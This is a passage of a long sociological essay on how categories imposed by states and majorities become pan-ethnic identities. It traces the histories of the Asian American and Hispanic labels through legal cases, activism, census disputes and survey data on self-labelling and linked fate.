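# How outside categorization creates pan-ethnic identities, and whether AI systems could form one

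## How a category imposed from outside can become an identity

A pan-ethnic identity is one shared by several ethnic or national-origin groups that keep their own names and differences. "Asian American" and "Latino" in the United States are examples. Many of these identities began when a government or a majority population put distinct peoples in one category, usually without much interest in what those peoples called themselves. Some of the people in the category later came to identify with it, while others never did, or did for a while and stopped.

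A woman in Los Angeles whose parents came from Seoul might call herself Korean at home but be "Asian" on a hospital form, because that is the box the form offers. At a march against attacks on elderly Chinese and Filipino neighbors, she might call herself Asian American and mean it. The box is an example of outside categorization, the sorting of people into a group by a state, a majority or another outsider, whether or not they accept it. Koreans are a subgroup, one of the peoples placed inside the wider category. The same woman may well also engage in disidentification, which means distancing oneself from a subgroup, or from a whole category, that outsiders confuse one with. She does this if a stranger shouts at her about China and she answers that she is Korean, not Chinese.

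*The Correlates of Panethnic Identification* (Jang, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) describes pan-ethnic identities as layered. People keep their national-origin identity alongside the wider one, and the setting brings out one or the other. The paper takes its definition from a 2014 review by the sociologists Dina Okamoto and G. Cristina Mora, who define panethnicity as the building of a collective category that joins various ethnic, religious or national-origin groups. They see a central tension between the sense of unity needed to build the wider category and the subgroups' desire to keep what makes them distinct. For example, a pan-ethnic association that meets in Korean will lose everyone who doesn't speak it, but may lose the Korean grandparents if it switches to English. In the studies that Jang and colleagues review, some immigrant groups regard the wider identity as a complement to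 the national one, and others regard it as a threat. Okamoto's *Redefining Race* (2014) describes building ties between communities while recognizing their diversity as the hallmark of panethnicity. If the subgroups dissolved altogether, the result would be closer to assimilation into a single new people.

### Categories and groups

Outsiders can put people in one category even if those people never see themselves as a group. Since 1994, the sociologist Richard Jenkins has built his account of ethnicity on the distinction between group identification, in which people define themselves as belonging together, and categorization, in which others define them. Jenkins (2014), in *Social Identity*, treats categorization as the external side of identification. Both require some similarity, as Jenkins notes in an earlier edition of the book, but members of a group see the similarity themselves, while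 a category requires only that the classifier have a criterion. A tax office could make a category of all left-handed dentists without any of them ever hearing of it.

Categories affect even people who reject them, because those who classify others often have the power to act on the classification. Jenkins argues in *Rethinking Ethnicity* that power and authority are basic to how categorization works, and he retells the case of a man whose own view of his identity made no difference to how he was treated. In 1935 an Australian hotel threw out a fair-skinned man of part-Indigenous descent for being Aboriginal. The mission station where he lived then refused to let him in because he was not Aboriginal, and he could not take his children away because they were Aboriginal. Police in the next town arrested him as an Aboriginal vagrant. During the war recruiters turned him down as an Aboriginal,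 so he enlisted in another state as a non-Aboriginal. Afterwards the Returned Servicemen's Club excluded him as an Aboriginal.

Jenkins also distinguishes the nominal side of an identity, which is its name, from the virtual side, which is what bearing that name means in a person's life. The name can stay the same while the experience behind it changes or differs from person to person. Marking "Asian" on an application may lose one woman a job interview and have no effect on another. Jenkins borrows from the anthropologist Anthony Cohen the idea that symbols of community work partly because they are vague, so members can share a symbol while each giving it their own meaning. This partly eases the tension that Okamoto and Mora describe, since people can rally under a common name without agreeing on what it means.

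In *Ethnicity without Groups* (2004), the sociologist Rogers Brubaker warns against "groupism", the habit of treating ethnic groups, races and nations as bounded units with interests and a will of their own, as when a newspaper explains what Hispanics want. He writes that a category is at best a potential basis for a group, and proposes that researchers treat "groupness" as a quantity that varies by place and time and is sometimes almost absent. He did fieldwork in Cluj, a Transylvanian town whose Romanian mayor campaigned noisily against Hungarians, and found that most residents were indifferent to the campaign, although ethnicity pervaded their daily lives. Where ethnic conflict does break out, the parties to it are mostly organizations (ministries, churches, newspapers, armed bands) that claim to speak for a people. Their leaders talk as though the group already existed, hoping to help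 bring it about. Brubaker criticizes scholars who adopt this way of talking, but not the leaders, since it is part of their job.

Jenkins agrees with Brubaker only up to a point. Brubaker defines a group as people who interact, recognize one another, communicate, feel solidarity and can act together, which very few ethnic groups do. Many more qualify under Jenkins's definition, which requires only that members recognize that the group exists and that they belong to it. He sees no sense in calling groups unreal and "groupness" real, because groups consist only of groupness. Much of this disagreement is about how to define "group". Jenkins's definition is more useful for comparing cases because it leaves open whether members feel solidarity or can act together. Brubaker's warning still applies under that definition, though, because a census category of twenty million people doesn't show whether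 any of them see themselves as belonging together.

*Conceptual Confusions and Divides* (Cornell and Hartmann, 2004) examines how an identity that outsiders assign to people can become one they assert for themselves. It treats race as mostly assigned, a claim by the powerful about who "they" are, and ethnicity as mostly asserted, a group's claim about who "we" are. Panethnicity typically starts as an assigned identity. European colonists and their descendants grouped many indigenous nations together as "Indians", many African peoples as "Negroes" and many Asian peoples as "Orientals". They may have seen the differences among those peoples, but they considered them minor compared with the difference from themselves.

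According to Cornell and Hartmann, the people inside the category then begin to take it over. They first leave the boundary where it is and contest the meaning and low worth that outsiders have attached to it. Once they have meanings of their own, they contest how outsiders use the boundary. This would explain why even people who resent a classification organize under its name.

Many people reject a category imposed on them. Cornell and Hartmann cite a 1999 study by the sociologist Mary Waters of West Indian immigrants in New York, who were classed as black on arrival. The immigrants soon found that the label brought discrimination and fewer chances of getting ahead, and many responded by insisting that they were West Indian. The more socially mobile they were, the more strongly they held on to that identity. Poorer immigrants, who shared their social world with disadvantaged black Americans,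 tended to accept the classification, partly so that their neighbors would not accuse them of "acting white". Both groups were given the same label, but accepting it had different consequences for each.

### The looping effect

The philosopher Ian Hacking, who spent decades studying classifications of people, including multiple personality, fugue and the poverty line, worked out a more general mechanism. In *Kinds of People*, Hacking (2007) says he is interested in how classifications affect the people classified, and how those effects then change the classifications. He had already called this the "looping effect" in *Making Up People*, a 2006 essay in the London Review of Books.

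The loop runs roughly as follows.

1. Somebody with authority sorts people and names the sort.
2. Institutions act on the name. They count the people under it, treat them, hire them, fund them or keep them out.
3. The people respond. They may live up to the description, hide from it, or organize around it.
4. They are now no longer quite the people whom the classifier described (Hacking calls them "moving targets"), so the old description fits badly and the classifier revises it. The revised classification starts another round.

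Suppose a city health department counts patients as "Asian" and funds clinics by that count. A Korean clinic and a Cambodian clinic apply together because the funding is for "Asian" patients. Their staff share an office for some years and get used to calling themselves Asian. The joint clinic then petitions the department to break its figures down by national origin, because the single figure hides the Cambodian patients' different illnesses, and the department redesigns its form. The category led the staff to form a group that uses the name for itself, and that group then changed the category.

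People can learn what others call them and change their behavior accordingly, whereas the quark and the term "quark" do not interact, as Drabek (2010) points out in *Issues in the Rhetoric of Science*. His example of multiple personality disorder also shows that such a loop can confirm a classification as easily as upset it, since patients given the diagnosis often come to show the traits that go with it. The loop can start without a scientific theory. Lambert, in *Hacking and Human Kinds*, stresses how often Hacking wrote about governments. Nineteenth-century officials obsessively classified the motives of suicides, and according to Hacking this helped create some of the practices that surround suicide, such as leaving a note.

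In step 3, people may respond because they know about the classification and what it is supposed to mean, or they may respond to how they are treated without thinking about the name. A worker who finds every decent job closed to her will react to that whether or not she has read the form her employer relied on. Step 4 is the least certain, because an official category can stay the same for decades while the people in it change considerably. Some West Indian New Yorkers held on to their island identities and others accepted the label, though both groups were responding to the same classification, so the looping effect alone doesn't explain when people will unite.

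### Shared culture or shared position

Sociologists have two main explanations of when a category imposed from outside will become an identity. The cultural explanation is that subgroups unite when they share a language or a religion. A common language makes people feel alike and lets them talk to each other, without which it is hard to organize. The structural explanation is that subgroups unite when they occupy a similar position in society, with similar incomes and schooling, the same kinds of jobs, the same neighborhoods, and the same treatment from the state.

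In a 1990 article, Lopez and Espiritu weighed the two explanations by comparing four populations in the United States: Asian Americans, Native Americans, Latinos and "Indo Americans" (people with origins in the Indian subcontinent). They defined pan-ethnicity as the growth of bridging organizations and solidarity among subgroups. If shared culture were the main cause, Latinos, who share Spanish and Catholicism, should have developed far more of it than the other groups, and Asian Americans, who share neither a language nor a religion, should have developed little. Instead, they found the greatest pan-ethnic development and potential among Asian Americans and Indo Americans, whose subgroups were culturally diverse but structurally the most alike. They concluded that structural factors matter more than cultural ones.

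Lopez and Espiritu's result is suggestive, but four cases in one country can't separate income from geography or from official racial classification, and "potential" is a matter of judgment. Later survey work also complicates it. Jang and colleagues used two comparable national surveys to ask which individuals prefer a pan-ethnic label to a national-origin term. Among both Asian Americans and Latinos, people were more likely to prefer the pan-ethnic label the more generations had passed since immigration. Asian Americans who were older or more proficient in English were also more likely to prefer it, and English is the language in which a Korean and a Vietnamese American are likely to talk. Among Latinos, political affiliation and religiosity also predicted the preference, although Jang and colleagues had expected frequent attendance at services to tie people more closely to their national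 origin. Culture therefore seems to affect at least the choice of label. This doesn't overturn Lopez and Espiritu's finding, because they examined which populations build organizations rather than which label individuals choose.

An outside category often produces the shared position that its members have in common, which complicates the structural explanation. If employers think of all Asians as interchangeable and hire them for the same narrow range of work, Asians of different origins end up working side by side with the same grievances. *Toward a Theory of Panethnicity* (Okamoto 2003) compared this kind of occupational segregation with competition against other ethnic or racial groups as a cause of joint Asian American action. According to Jang and colleagues, Okamoto found that Asians of different national origins organized together more often where they had similar occupations and worked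 apart from other races. An outside category can therefore create an identity by affecting who works together, without persuading anyone to adopt it.

The social psychologist Henri Tajfel argued that an arbitrary label in a laboratory is enough to produce in-group favoritism, which means treating members of one's own group better than outsiders or trusting them more. Experimenters call a group defined only by such a label a minimal group. If Tajfel was right, a category might affect the people in it even if they share no culture or interests, though favoring strangers with the same label is much less than joining them in a protest.

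### Four outcomes

People who argue over whether a pan-ethnic identity "really exists" are often looking at different evidence. Any history of a category can be checked for four outcomes, which need to be kept separate.

Outsiders' use of the label is the easiest part to document. Census schedules, statutes, court rulings and newspapers show when the label appears and whom it covers. They don't show how those people regard it. Some may never have heard of it, and others may be trying hard to escape it, as the upwardly mobile West Indians were.

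Surveys can measure how many people use a pan-ethnic label for themselves, but the results depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Panethnicity as a reactive identity* reports that one-fifth of respondents to the 2013 National Survey of Latinos most often called themselves "Hispanic/Latino", rather than using a national-origin term or "American". Jang and colleagues also give a figure of about 20 percent for Asian Americans. A question about the label people use *most often* counts somebody who says "Mexican" first and "Latina" second as a national-origin identifier, so it misses many people who readily use the wider label in some settings. A question that offers only wide labels overcounts pan-ethnic identity, because some respondents may just be choosing the closest available option.

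Linked fate is the belief that what happens to others in one's category affects one's own life. Surveys usually ask whether people believe this, in roughly those words, and then how much they think it affects them. A person can use the label without holding the belief. A prosperous third-generation Japanese American, for example, may call himself Asian American and think that the troubles of Hmong refugees don't affect him. People can also feel a linked fate with others in the category while disliking the label. Brubaker points out that a whole population category can be the target of organized violence even when its members are unable to act together. Someone who knows that attackers won't ask which country her parents came from has reason to believe that her fate is tied to that of others in the category.

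Joint action means organizing, protesting, voting or fighting together under the shared category. Researchers measure it by counting events and organizations or comparing votes. Joint action takes more than a shared belief. It also requires money, meeting places, a common language and people willing to organize, and anyone who shares the belief can still leave the work to others. Using the label doesn't reliably predict joint action either. Jang and colleagues cite Martínez and Gonzalez's finding that Latinos who put the pan-ethnic label first were less likely to be registered to vote than those who called themselves "American". Registration is a rough sign of political activity and doesn't measure joint Latino action, but the finding is a reason not to assume that the label has mobilized the people who adopt it.

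The four can occur in sequence, with outsiders naming a category, insiders adopting the name, and solidarity and then action following, but sometimes action comes before widespread solidarity. In early 1998 the Kosovo Liberation Army, then small and badly equipped, stepped up its attacks on Serb policemen to provoke reprisals. The reprisals fell mostly on civilians. Solidarity rose sharply among both Kosovo Albanians and Kosovo Serbs, and the group gained recruits and money. Brubaker acknowledges that it had a good deal to build on from earlier phases of the conflict, but he reads the polarization as a result of the violence and not its cause. A few people had acted in the name of the category, and the consequences gave many others a reason to feel they belonged to it.

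## Asian Americans

For much of American history, the law defined Asians mainly as people who could not become naturalized citizens. From 1790 only "free white persons" could naturalize, and in 1870 Congress extended this right only to black immigrants. The Chinese Exclusion Act of 1882 explicitly barred the Chinese from naturalizing. The peoples whom the census now calls Asian share this exclusion from citizenship and from the legal status of being white, although, as Lee and Ramakrishnan (2019) point out in *Who counts as Asian*, they don't share a language, a religion or a history of migration to the United States.

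Congress passed no equivalent of the 1882 act against the Japanese. In 1922, Takao Ozawa asked the Supreme Court to treat him as white because his skin was lighter than that of many white immigrants. The justices rejected color as a test because it varies so much among people of the same race that the races would merge "without any practical line of separation". In 1923, Bhagat Singh Thind argued that he was white because ethnologists classed Indians as Caucasian, whatever their color. The Court held that ethnology didn't settle the matter either, because neither Congress nor ordinary Americans had Indians in mind when they spoke of white persons. It put Indians with the "Asiatic stock". Iranians and Armenians could still naturalize, since the federal government classed them as white.

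The Court used a different test each time, and both men lost. The rulings also affected land ownership, because several western states barred "aliens ineligible to citizenship" from owning farmland. Japanese and Punjabi immigrants who farmed in California therefore faced the same obstacle for the same reason. The structural explanation of pan-ethnic identity starts from this kind of shared position, but it didn't unite the two groups at the time. Ozawa and Thind each asked to be classified as white, and neither asked the Court to open citizenship to Asians in general.

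During the Second World War, Asian groups in the United States had much stronger reasons to distance themselves from one another. After the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, *Life* magazine printed annotated photographs as a guide to telling Japanese faces from Chinese ones. Many Chinese Americans wore buttons or carried cards that said they were Chinese. Korean immigrants wore badges too, and had particular reason to, since Japan had annexed Korea in 1910 and American officials could treat them as enemy subjects. The government removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast and held them in camps. In 1943 Congress repealed Chinese exclusion, largely to support the alliance with China, and allowed Chinese immigrants to naturalize.

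This was disidentification, and it was a sensible response for the people who practiced it. China was an ally, and magazines were telling the public to learn the difference between Chinese and Japanese people. A Chinese grocer could make himself safer by wearing a button that showed he wasn't Japanese, but the button did nothing for the Japanese family next door and implied that they were the right people to be angry with. People seem to have little reason to unite under a shared category while each subgroup has a decent chance of convincing outsiders that it doesn't belong in that category.

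### The students of 1968

Espiritu, in *Asian American Panethnicity*, argues that pan-Asian unity wasn't feasible before World War II, because most Asians in the United States were immigrants without a common language. Immigration restrictions unintentionally changed this. Few newcomers arrived while earlier immigrants had children and grandchildren, and by 1960 about two-thirds of California's Asian population was US-born. English was now a common language for the grandchildren of immigrants from places such as Canton and Hiroshima.

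They had also begun to live near each other. Economic and residential barriers weakened after the war, and the old single-nationality enclaves became mixed. From the early 1960s, Asian Americans of various origins moved into suburbs outside the main Asian communities of the San Francisco Bay Area. They were a small part of the suburban population but tended to cluster, and on some blocks they were the majority. These changes made it possible for people to think of themselves as Asian American, but don't explain why anyone did.

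College students of Asian ancestry added a political program, drawing on anticolonial revolutions in Asia and on black and Chicano nationalism. They saw themselves as allies of other "Third World" minorities in the United States. Activists at Berkeley introduced the term "Asian American" in 1968 to replace "Oriental". The change is a good example of what Cornell and Hartmann describe as the first stage of taking over an assigned identity, since the students left the boundary roughly where outsiders had drawn it and changed what it meant. According to Espiritu, they built the new meaning around shared resistance to Western imperialism and American racism. They had a model in Black Power, which had already turned "black" from an insult into a source of pride.

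The early movement spread quickly but was narrower than its name. In the strike at San Francisco State that began in November 1968, the Asian American Political Alliance, a Chinese group and a Filipino group formed an "Asian contingent". The Alliance was open to all Asians, but SPARC's *1960s Yellow Power* notes that its members there were mostly Japanese American. Within two years, by the same account, at least forty grassroots organizations and four newspapers were using the Asian American name. Three groups still made up almost all of the Asian American population in 1970. Espiritu cites figures of 41 percent Japanese American, 30 percent Chinese American and 24 percent Filipino American.

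Public money then gave people outside the campuses a reason to use the label. Espiritu describes how welfare agencies and affirmative action programs often treated all Asian Americans as a single administrative unit. A Japanese senior center and a Filipino job-training office had a better chance of getting public funds if they applied together, partly because together they represented more people and partly because officials worked with the category "Asian." By the mid-1970s, professionals and community leaders who had little interest in revolution were lobbying under the name the students had coined. Older organizations that represented a single nationality, such as the Japanese American Citizens League, began to take up issues that affected all Asians.

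### The killing of Vincent Chin

In June 1982 Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draftsman, was celebrating his upcoming wedding at a club in Highland Park, a city inside Detroit. He got into a fight with Ronald Ebens, a Chrysler supervisor, and Ebens's stepson Michael Nitz, a laid-off autoworker. Detroit was then losing jobs to Japanese carmakers, and a dancer at the club later testified that Ebens had blamed people like Chin for it. After the fight, the two men went looking for Chin and found him outside a restaurant, where Ebens beat him with a baseball bat. Chin died four days later. In 1983 a county judge sentenced each man to three years' probation and a $3,000 fine for manslaughter.

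The sentence caused as much anger as the killing. Asian Americans in Detroit founded American Citizens for Justice, which pressed for a federal prosecution, and in 1984 a federal jury convicted Ebens of violating Chin's civil rights. An appeals court overturned the conviction, and a second jury acquitted him in 1987. No finding of a racial motive therefore stood in court, and Espiritu writes that the attackers "allegedly" mistook Chin for Japanese. But the protesters believed that any of them could have been the victim. Espiritu reports that the case united Asian Americans across generations, classes and national origins, and that for some it was their first pan-Asian activity. They later campaigned for official statistics on anti-Asian crime.

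During the war, outsiders had tried to distinguish Chinese from Japanese, so a Chinese American could benefit from stressing the difference. If Chin's attackers took him for Japanese, or didn't care which he was, stressing it offered no protection. Each subgroup had a reason to care about violence against the others, since the next attacker might, for example, take a Japanese American for Chinese.

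The Chin case built on pan-Asian solidarity that already existed. In a 2006 study that Espiritu summarizes, Okamoto traced 55 national pan-Asian organizations from 1970 to 1998 and found that the peak came in 1980, two years before Chin died. The organizations and newspapers that could turn one killing into a national cause mostly came out of the earlier movement. A similar death in 1950 would probably have concerned only Chinese Americans.

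The 2000 Pilot National Asian American Political Survey, conducted in several cities and languages, suggests that discrimination may strengthen pan-Asian identification among people born in the United States but not among those born in Asia. According to the researchers Espiritu quotes, immigrants who faced discrimination appeared to feel "alienated or petrified" instead. Someone who grew up hearing "go back to China" has had years to learn that it is aimed at anyone who looks Asian, whereas a recent immigrant from Manila may just conclude that some Americans are dangerous, and stay at home.

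### Counted together and counted apart

Half a century after Thind tried to have Indians classed as white, Indian organizations worked to undo that classification. The census was counting Indian Americans as white, mainly on the ground that they weren't a minority that suffered discrimination, and the Association of Indians in America lobbied to have them counted as Asian. Asian American Policy Review's *The Brown Asian American Movement* reports that they had succeeded by the 1980 census, which added an "Asian Indian" entry. Indians were no more like the Japanese than before, but belonging to an official minority now had practical value in civil rights enforcement and public programs, and being Asian no longer made immigrants ineligible for citizenship.

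For both the 1980 and the 1990 census, the Census Bureau proposed to collapse all the Asian racial codes into one summary category. Asian American legislators and organizations fought the plan, and the Bureau eventually agreed to count subgroups such as Koreans and Filipinos separately. Espiritu points out that the National Coalition for an Accurate Count of Asian Pacific Americans and other pan-Asian bodies led the campaign, with support from single-nationality groups. They wanted an accurate Asian and Pacific total as well as the separate figures, and they objected only to the lack of subgroup categories, so the demand for separate counts need not be evidence against a pan-Asian identity.

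A pan-Asian organization has good reasons to want both a total count of Asian Americans and a detailed count by group. The total makes them numerous enough for politicians to notice. The detailed count shows which groups need help, which an average hides. According to figures that Espiritu cites, the mean household income in 2000 was $88,122 for Japanese Americans and $47,153 for Southeast Asians other than Vietnamese. An official who saw only the average for Asians might reasonably decide that the Hmong needed no help.

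Some subgroups wanted to be counted outside the broader category, not just listed separately within it. Asian American Policy Review recounts that Filipino American lobbyists campaigned for a 1988 California law requiring the state's personnel surveys and statistics to list Filipinos as Filipinos rather than under Asian, Pacific Islander or Hispanic. Pacific Islanders went further and left the category, which the 1977 federal race standard had defined as "Asian or Pacific Islander". Native Hawaiians objected that the combined figures hid their relative poverty because the more prosperous Asian population was far larger. Many asked to move to the American Indian category, which tribal governments opposed. In 1997 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets the standard, created a separate category for "Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander".

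Both disputes began with a complaint about averages, but only the Native Hawaiian dispute split the category. Asian subgroups could get what they wanted from separate counts within the category, and they needed its size to win the argument for them. Native Hawaiians also had a claim as an indigenous people whose islands the United States had annexed, and sharing a category with immigrants from Asia did little to advance that claim. The groups still cooperate, and many organizations still call themselves Asian American and Pacific Islander.

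### Working together

Most of the history so far rests on particular episodes, and it's easy to choose episodes that fit a story. To compare explanations systematically, Okamoto (2003) built a new data set tracking collective action by Asian Americans over time, and asked under what conditions people of different national origins acted together.

Two theories lead to opposite predictions about when Asian Americans will act together. Competition theory holds that ethnic groups mobilize when they begin to want the same jobs, housing or political offices as their neighbors. Joint Asian action should therefore become more common as Asians leave separate trades and compete with white, black or Latino workers. The other theory concerns what sociologists call a cultural division of labor, in which ethnic groups are concentrated in particular occupations. People confined to the same few occupations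 meet at work, share complaints about pay and promotion, and come to see that their prospects are likely linked. On this theory, joint action should be more common when Asians are more separated from other workers.

The results favored the division of labor:

- Joint Asian action was more frequent when Asians as a whole worked in different occupations from everyone else.
- It was less frequent when the Asian subgroups worked in different occupations from one another.
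- Competition among the subgroups discouraged it.
- Organizing along single-nationality lines generally made it more frequent.

Okamoto's results imply that Asian groups act together more when they work in the same industry, apart from other workers, than when each group works in a different one. Suppose Chinese, Filipino and Vietnamese women all sew in the same garment district, and few others do. They share employers, foremen and bus routes, and news of a wage dispute in one workshop soon reaches the others. If instead the Chinese women sew, the Filipino women are nurses and the Vietnamese women work in nail salons, outsiders may still think of them all as Asian, but they rarely meet and have few grievances in common.

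Competition theory has the most trouble explaining the effect of segregating Asians as a whole into separate occupations. Workers in separate occupations don't compete much with outsiders, so if outside competition united people, segregation should have gone with less joint action, but it went with more. The effect of segregation among subgroups shows that a common exclusion isn't enough if the people excluded never meet. Even when they do meet, people in the same line of work can easily become rivals for the same jobs when work is scarce, and Okamoto found that such rivalry divides them.

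Organizing by single nationality helped Asian American coalitions form, although it might have been expected to keep each group focused on its own affairs. Coalitions need partners with offices, members and someone to contact, and ethnic associations already had them. In her 2014 book, Okamoto describes San Francisco organizations that widened their scope after their original clients assimilated or dwindled. A Laotian organization took in refugees from other parts of Asia, a Chinese one opened to Filipinos and Vietnamese, and a Japanese one began to advocate for South Asians.

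*Towards a theory of panethnicity* (Okamoto, 2001), a broader dissertation on the same question, used census data, government documents, a directory of associations and national newspapers to study intermarriage and the founding of organizations as well as collective action. Occupational segregation again explained the results better than competition did. Gaps in newspaper coverage could distort a count of protests but could hardly produce the same pattern in marriages.

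The evidence still has limits. Newspapers miss small events and tend to report those with a clear label. Occupational segregation also changes slowly, over the same decades in which immigration rose and organizations multiplied, and a regression can only partly separate their effects. A count of events also doesn't show how the participants saw themselves. A Chinese seamstress can march with her Vietnamese colleagues over wages without coming to think of herself as Asian American.

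### What surveys find

In the 2000 pilot survey, Espiritu reports, 34 percent of respondents identified as ethnic Americans (such as "Korean American"), 30 percent by ethnic origin alone, and only 15 percent as "Asian American". When interviewers asked the others whether they had *ever* thought of themselves as Asian American, about half said yes. In total, close to six in ten accepted the label in some setting.

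*Diverse Cultures and Shared Experiences Shape Asian American Identities* (Ruiz, Noé-Bustamante and Shah, 2023) reports a much larger survey, in which the Pew Research Center questioned 7,006 Asian adults nationwide between July 2022 and January 2023. Fifty-two percent said they most often used an ethnic label, with or without "American". Sixteen percent mostly called themselves "Asian American" and 12 percent "Asian". On linked fate, 59 percent said that what happens to Asians in the United States affects their own lives at least to some extent, compared with about half in the 2000 survey. The figures vary considerably by origin group.

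| Origin group | Mostly use an ethnic label | Mostly use "Asian" or "Asian American" | Report linked fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 66% | 20% | 67% |
| Chinese | 51% | 35% | 65% |
| Japanese | 34% | 39% | 61% |
| Indian | 62% | 15% | 55% |
| Filipino | 61% | 20% | 54% |
| Vietnamese | 64% | 25% | 52% |
| All Asian adults | 52% | 28% | 59% |

Korean Americans are the most likely of the six groups to report linked fate but among the least likely to call themselves Asian, so their ranking on pan-ethnic identity depends on which of the two a researcher measures.

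Linked fate also does not depend on a belief in a common culture. Ninety percent of respondents said that Asians in the United States have many different cultures, and 9 percent said that they share one. But some people who use the label "Asian" may mean little by it. In Pew's 2021 focus groups, members of smaller origin groups said they default to "Asian" because other Americans don't recognize the name of their own group.

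Pan-ethnic labels also don't simply become more common the longer families have been in the US. Ruiz and colleagues found that immigrants and the US-born were about equally likely to call themselves "Asian" or "Asian American" (28 and 29 percent), although the US-born more often chose "Asian American". By the third generation, 31 percent mostly called themselves just "American". This seems to conflict with Jang and colleagues' finding that later generations prefer the pan-ethnic label. But they compared that label with a national-origin term, and someone who switches from "Japanese American" to "American" uses neither.

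Even people who feel some linked fate may feel it with only part of the group. When Congress was debating welfare cuts for immigrants in the mid-1990s, many affluent Asian Americans saw the cuts as a problem for refugees and the elderly. Espiritu recounts that many became interested once they learned that the bill would also have denied legal immigrants student loans and grants.

The COVID-19 pandemic came between the two surveys. Some Americans blamed people of Chinese appearance for the virus, and reports of harassment and assault rose sharply from 2020. The rise in linked fate from about half to 59 percent is roughly what one would expect if this hostility had drawn people together. Such an effect would also help explain why Chinese and Korean Americans report linked fate most often, since strangers could easily take either for Chinese. It doesn't explain why Vietnamese Americans report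 linked fate less than any other large group, even though three-quarters of them say that most people who passed them on the street would describe them as Asian, nearly the same share as among Korean Americans.

The comparison over time is weak as well. The 2000 survey covered a few cities and asked about "other groups of Asians", while the Pew survey was national and asked about Asians in the United States generally. The foreign-born share of Asian Americans also fell, from about 70 percent in 2000 to about 54 percent in the early 2020s. The share who chose the label "Asian American" barely changed, from 15 to 16 percent. Together, the two broad labels drew 28 percent, more than the roughly 20 percent that Jang and colleagues report from earlier data, but the surveys offered different options. Hostility since 2020 may well have strengthened the sense of shared danger, but the evidence that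 it changed what people call themselves is weaker. Better evidence would come from asking the same people the same question before and after the spring of 2020.

### Who counts as Asian

Filipino, South Asian and Southeast Asian Americans have long complained that "Asian American" in practice means East Asian. Early activists spoke of "Yellow Power", and many Filipinos protested that they were brown. Asian American Policy Review describes a Brown Asian Caucus at a national mental health conference in 1972, where Filipinos joined with Native Hawaiians, Samoans and Chamorros who also felt overlooked. They saw the benefit of belonging to a larger group, but they suspected that others would get most of it.

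Lee and Ramakrishnan used the 2016 National Asian American Survey to test how widely Americans share this narrow picture of the category. The telephone survey covered 4,393 adults with Asian ancestry, as well as white, black and Latino respondents. Interviewers read a list of groups in random order and asked how likely each was to be Asian or Asian American. Among all respondents, weighted to match the population, 81 percent said that Chinese people were very or somewhat likely to be Asian, 70 percent said so of Filipinos, 46 percent of Indians and 37 percent of Pakistanis. The figure for Pakistanis was not statistically distinguishable from the 31 percent for Arabs and Middle Easterners.

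Asian respondents were more inclusive, but they too ranked South Asians lower. Seventy-four percent of them counted Indians as Asian and 57 percent counted Pakistanis, whereas more than nine in ten Indians and Pakistanis counted their own group. Eighty-six percent of Asian respondents counted Filipinos, about as many as counted the Japanese and Koreans. This goes against earlier interview studies in which Filipinos described exclusion by East Asians. But when Lee and Ramakrishnan looked only at the answer "very likely", Filipinos fell behind the East Asian groups again.

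Different outsiders can categorize the same group differently. The government has classed Indians as Asian for decades, but most of the public still does not. Younger and more educated respondents were closer to the official definition, while immigrants who had lived longer in the United States were no closer to it than recent ones. Ruiz and colleagues found that 91 percent of Indian adults regard South Asians as Asian, but only 15 percent mostly call themselves Asian or Asian American. In 2020 the Census Bureau moved Afghans, Kazakhs and other Central Asians from the white category to the Asian one, but only 43 percent of Asian adults consider them Asian.

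Espiritu reports accusations that established Chinese and Japanese Americans monopolized funds and jobs meant for all Asian Americans, and used poorer groups as window dressing. She also cites Eileen Otis's ethnography of a pan-Asian agency in northern California. Nearly all of the agency's staff came from the richer Asian countries, and their better English helped them get the jobs. According to a count cited in Asian American Policy Review, half of the presenters at the Association for Asian American Studies conferences between 1995 and 2000 were Chinese or Japanese, and about 4 percent were Vietnamese, Cambodian, Lao or Hmong.

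The same commentary objects that activists are selective even in remembering anti-Asian violence. They constantly invoke Vincent Chin, but much less often mention Joseph Ileto, a Filipino American postal worker whom a white supremacist murdered in 1999, or the six people killed at a Sikh temple in Wisconsin in 2012. If common danger holds the category together, a subgroup has less reason to stay in it when its murdered members aren't counted as Asian.

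Most dissatisfied subgroups have stayed in the larger organizations and formed caucuses within them, but some have left. In 1999 Kababayan, a Filipino student organization at the University of California, Irvine, seceded from the campus Asian Pacific association and set up its own umbrella group, which got it more funding.

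## Hispanics and Latinos in the United States

Unlike Asian immigrants, who had no common language until their children grew up with English, Mexican Americans, Puerto Ricans and Cubans already shared Spanish. But in the 1960s they didn't think of themselves as one people, partly because they lived far apart. Most Mexican Americans were in the Southwest, Puerto Ricans had settled mainly in New York and other northeastern cities, and Cubans were arriving in Florida after Fidel Castro's revolution.

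Mexican Americans, Puerto Ricans and Cubans also wanted different things from the government. In an interview carried by GBH, the sociologist G. Cristina Mora describes Mexican Americans who faced segregated schools in California and sometimes Jim Crow restrictions in Texas. Puerto Ricans had similar complaints, but they were US citizens by birth and were also concerned with whether their island should become a state. They worried that an alliance with the far more numerous Mexican Americans would neglect their own issues. Many Cubans considered themselves white, so a campaign for minority rights had little to offer them, and they mostly wanted the US government to pay attention to Cuba.

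The census had no stable way of counting any of these groups. In 1930 it listed "Mexican" as a race, a label that the people it described rejected as an insult. In 1940 it used language instead. For 1960 the Census Bureau used a list of Spanish surnames compiled from the Mexico City and San Juan telephone books, but only in southwestern states, so a Rivera in the Bronx was not counted. The 1960 reports classed Latin American immigrants as white. *Making Hispanics* (Mora, 2014) reports that activists objected because this made it hard to show that the people they spoke for were an underrepresented minority. If Mexican American poverty is averaged into the figures for white people, nobody can cite it when asking for a job-training center.

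### How the category was built

Mora's book explains the category "Hispanic" by the needs of three kinds of organization. Activists wanted numbers that would bring in funding, census officials wanted data that people would trust, and Spanish-language broadcasters wanted a national market. In Mora's account, these organizations were mainly trying to survive and grow, and they found that the same category suited them all. In *Neither Villains nor Heroes*, a 2014 review of the book, the sociologist Christian Joppke praises it for having no central actor. Conservative writers had blamed the category on activists playing the race card, and many sociologists had treated it as a story of resistance to oppression.

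The main activist organization was the National Council of La Raza, which began as a Mexican American pressure group in the Southwest. When it asked for help with poor schools and unemployment, lawmakers in Washington told it that these were regional matters that didn't merit national funds. Puerto Ricans were protesting about the same problems in New York and Philadelphia. Together, Mexican Americans and Puerto Ricans could claim to be a national minority, with members on both coasts, and could apply for more grants.

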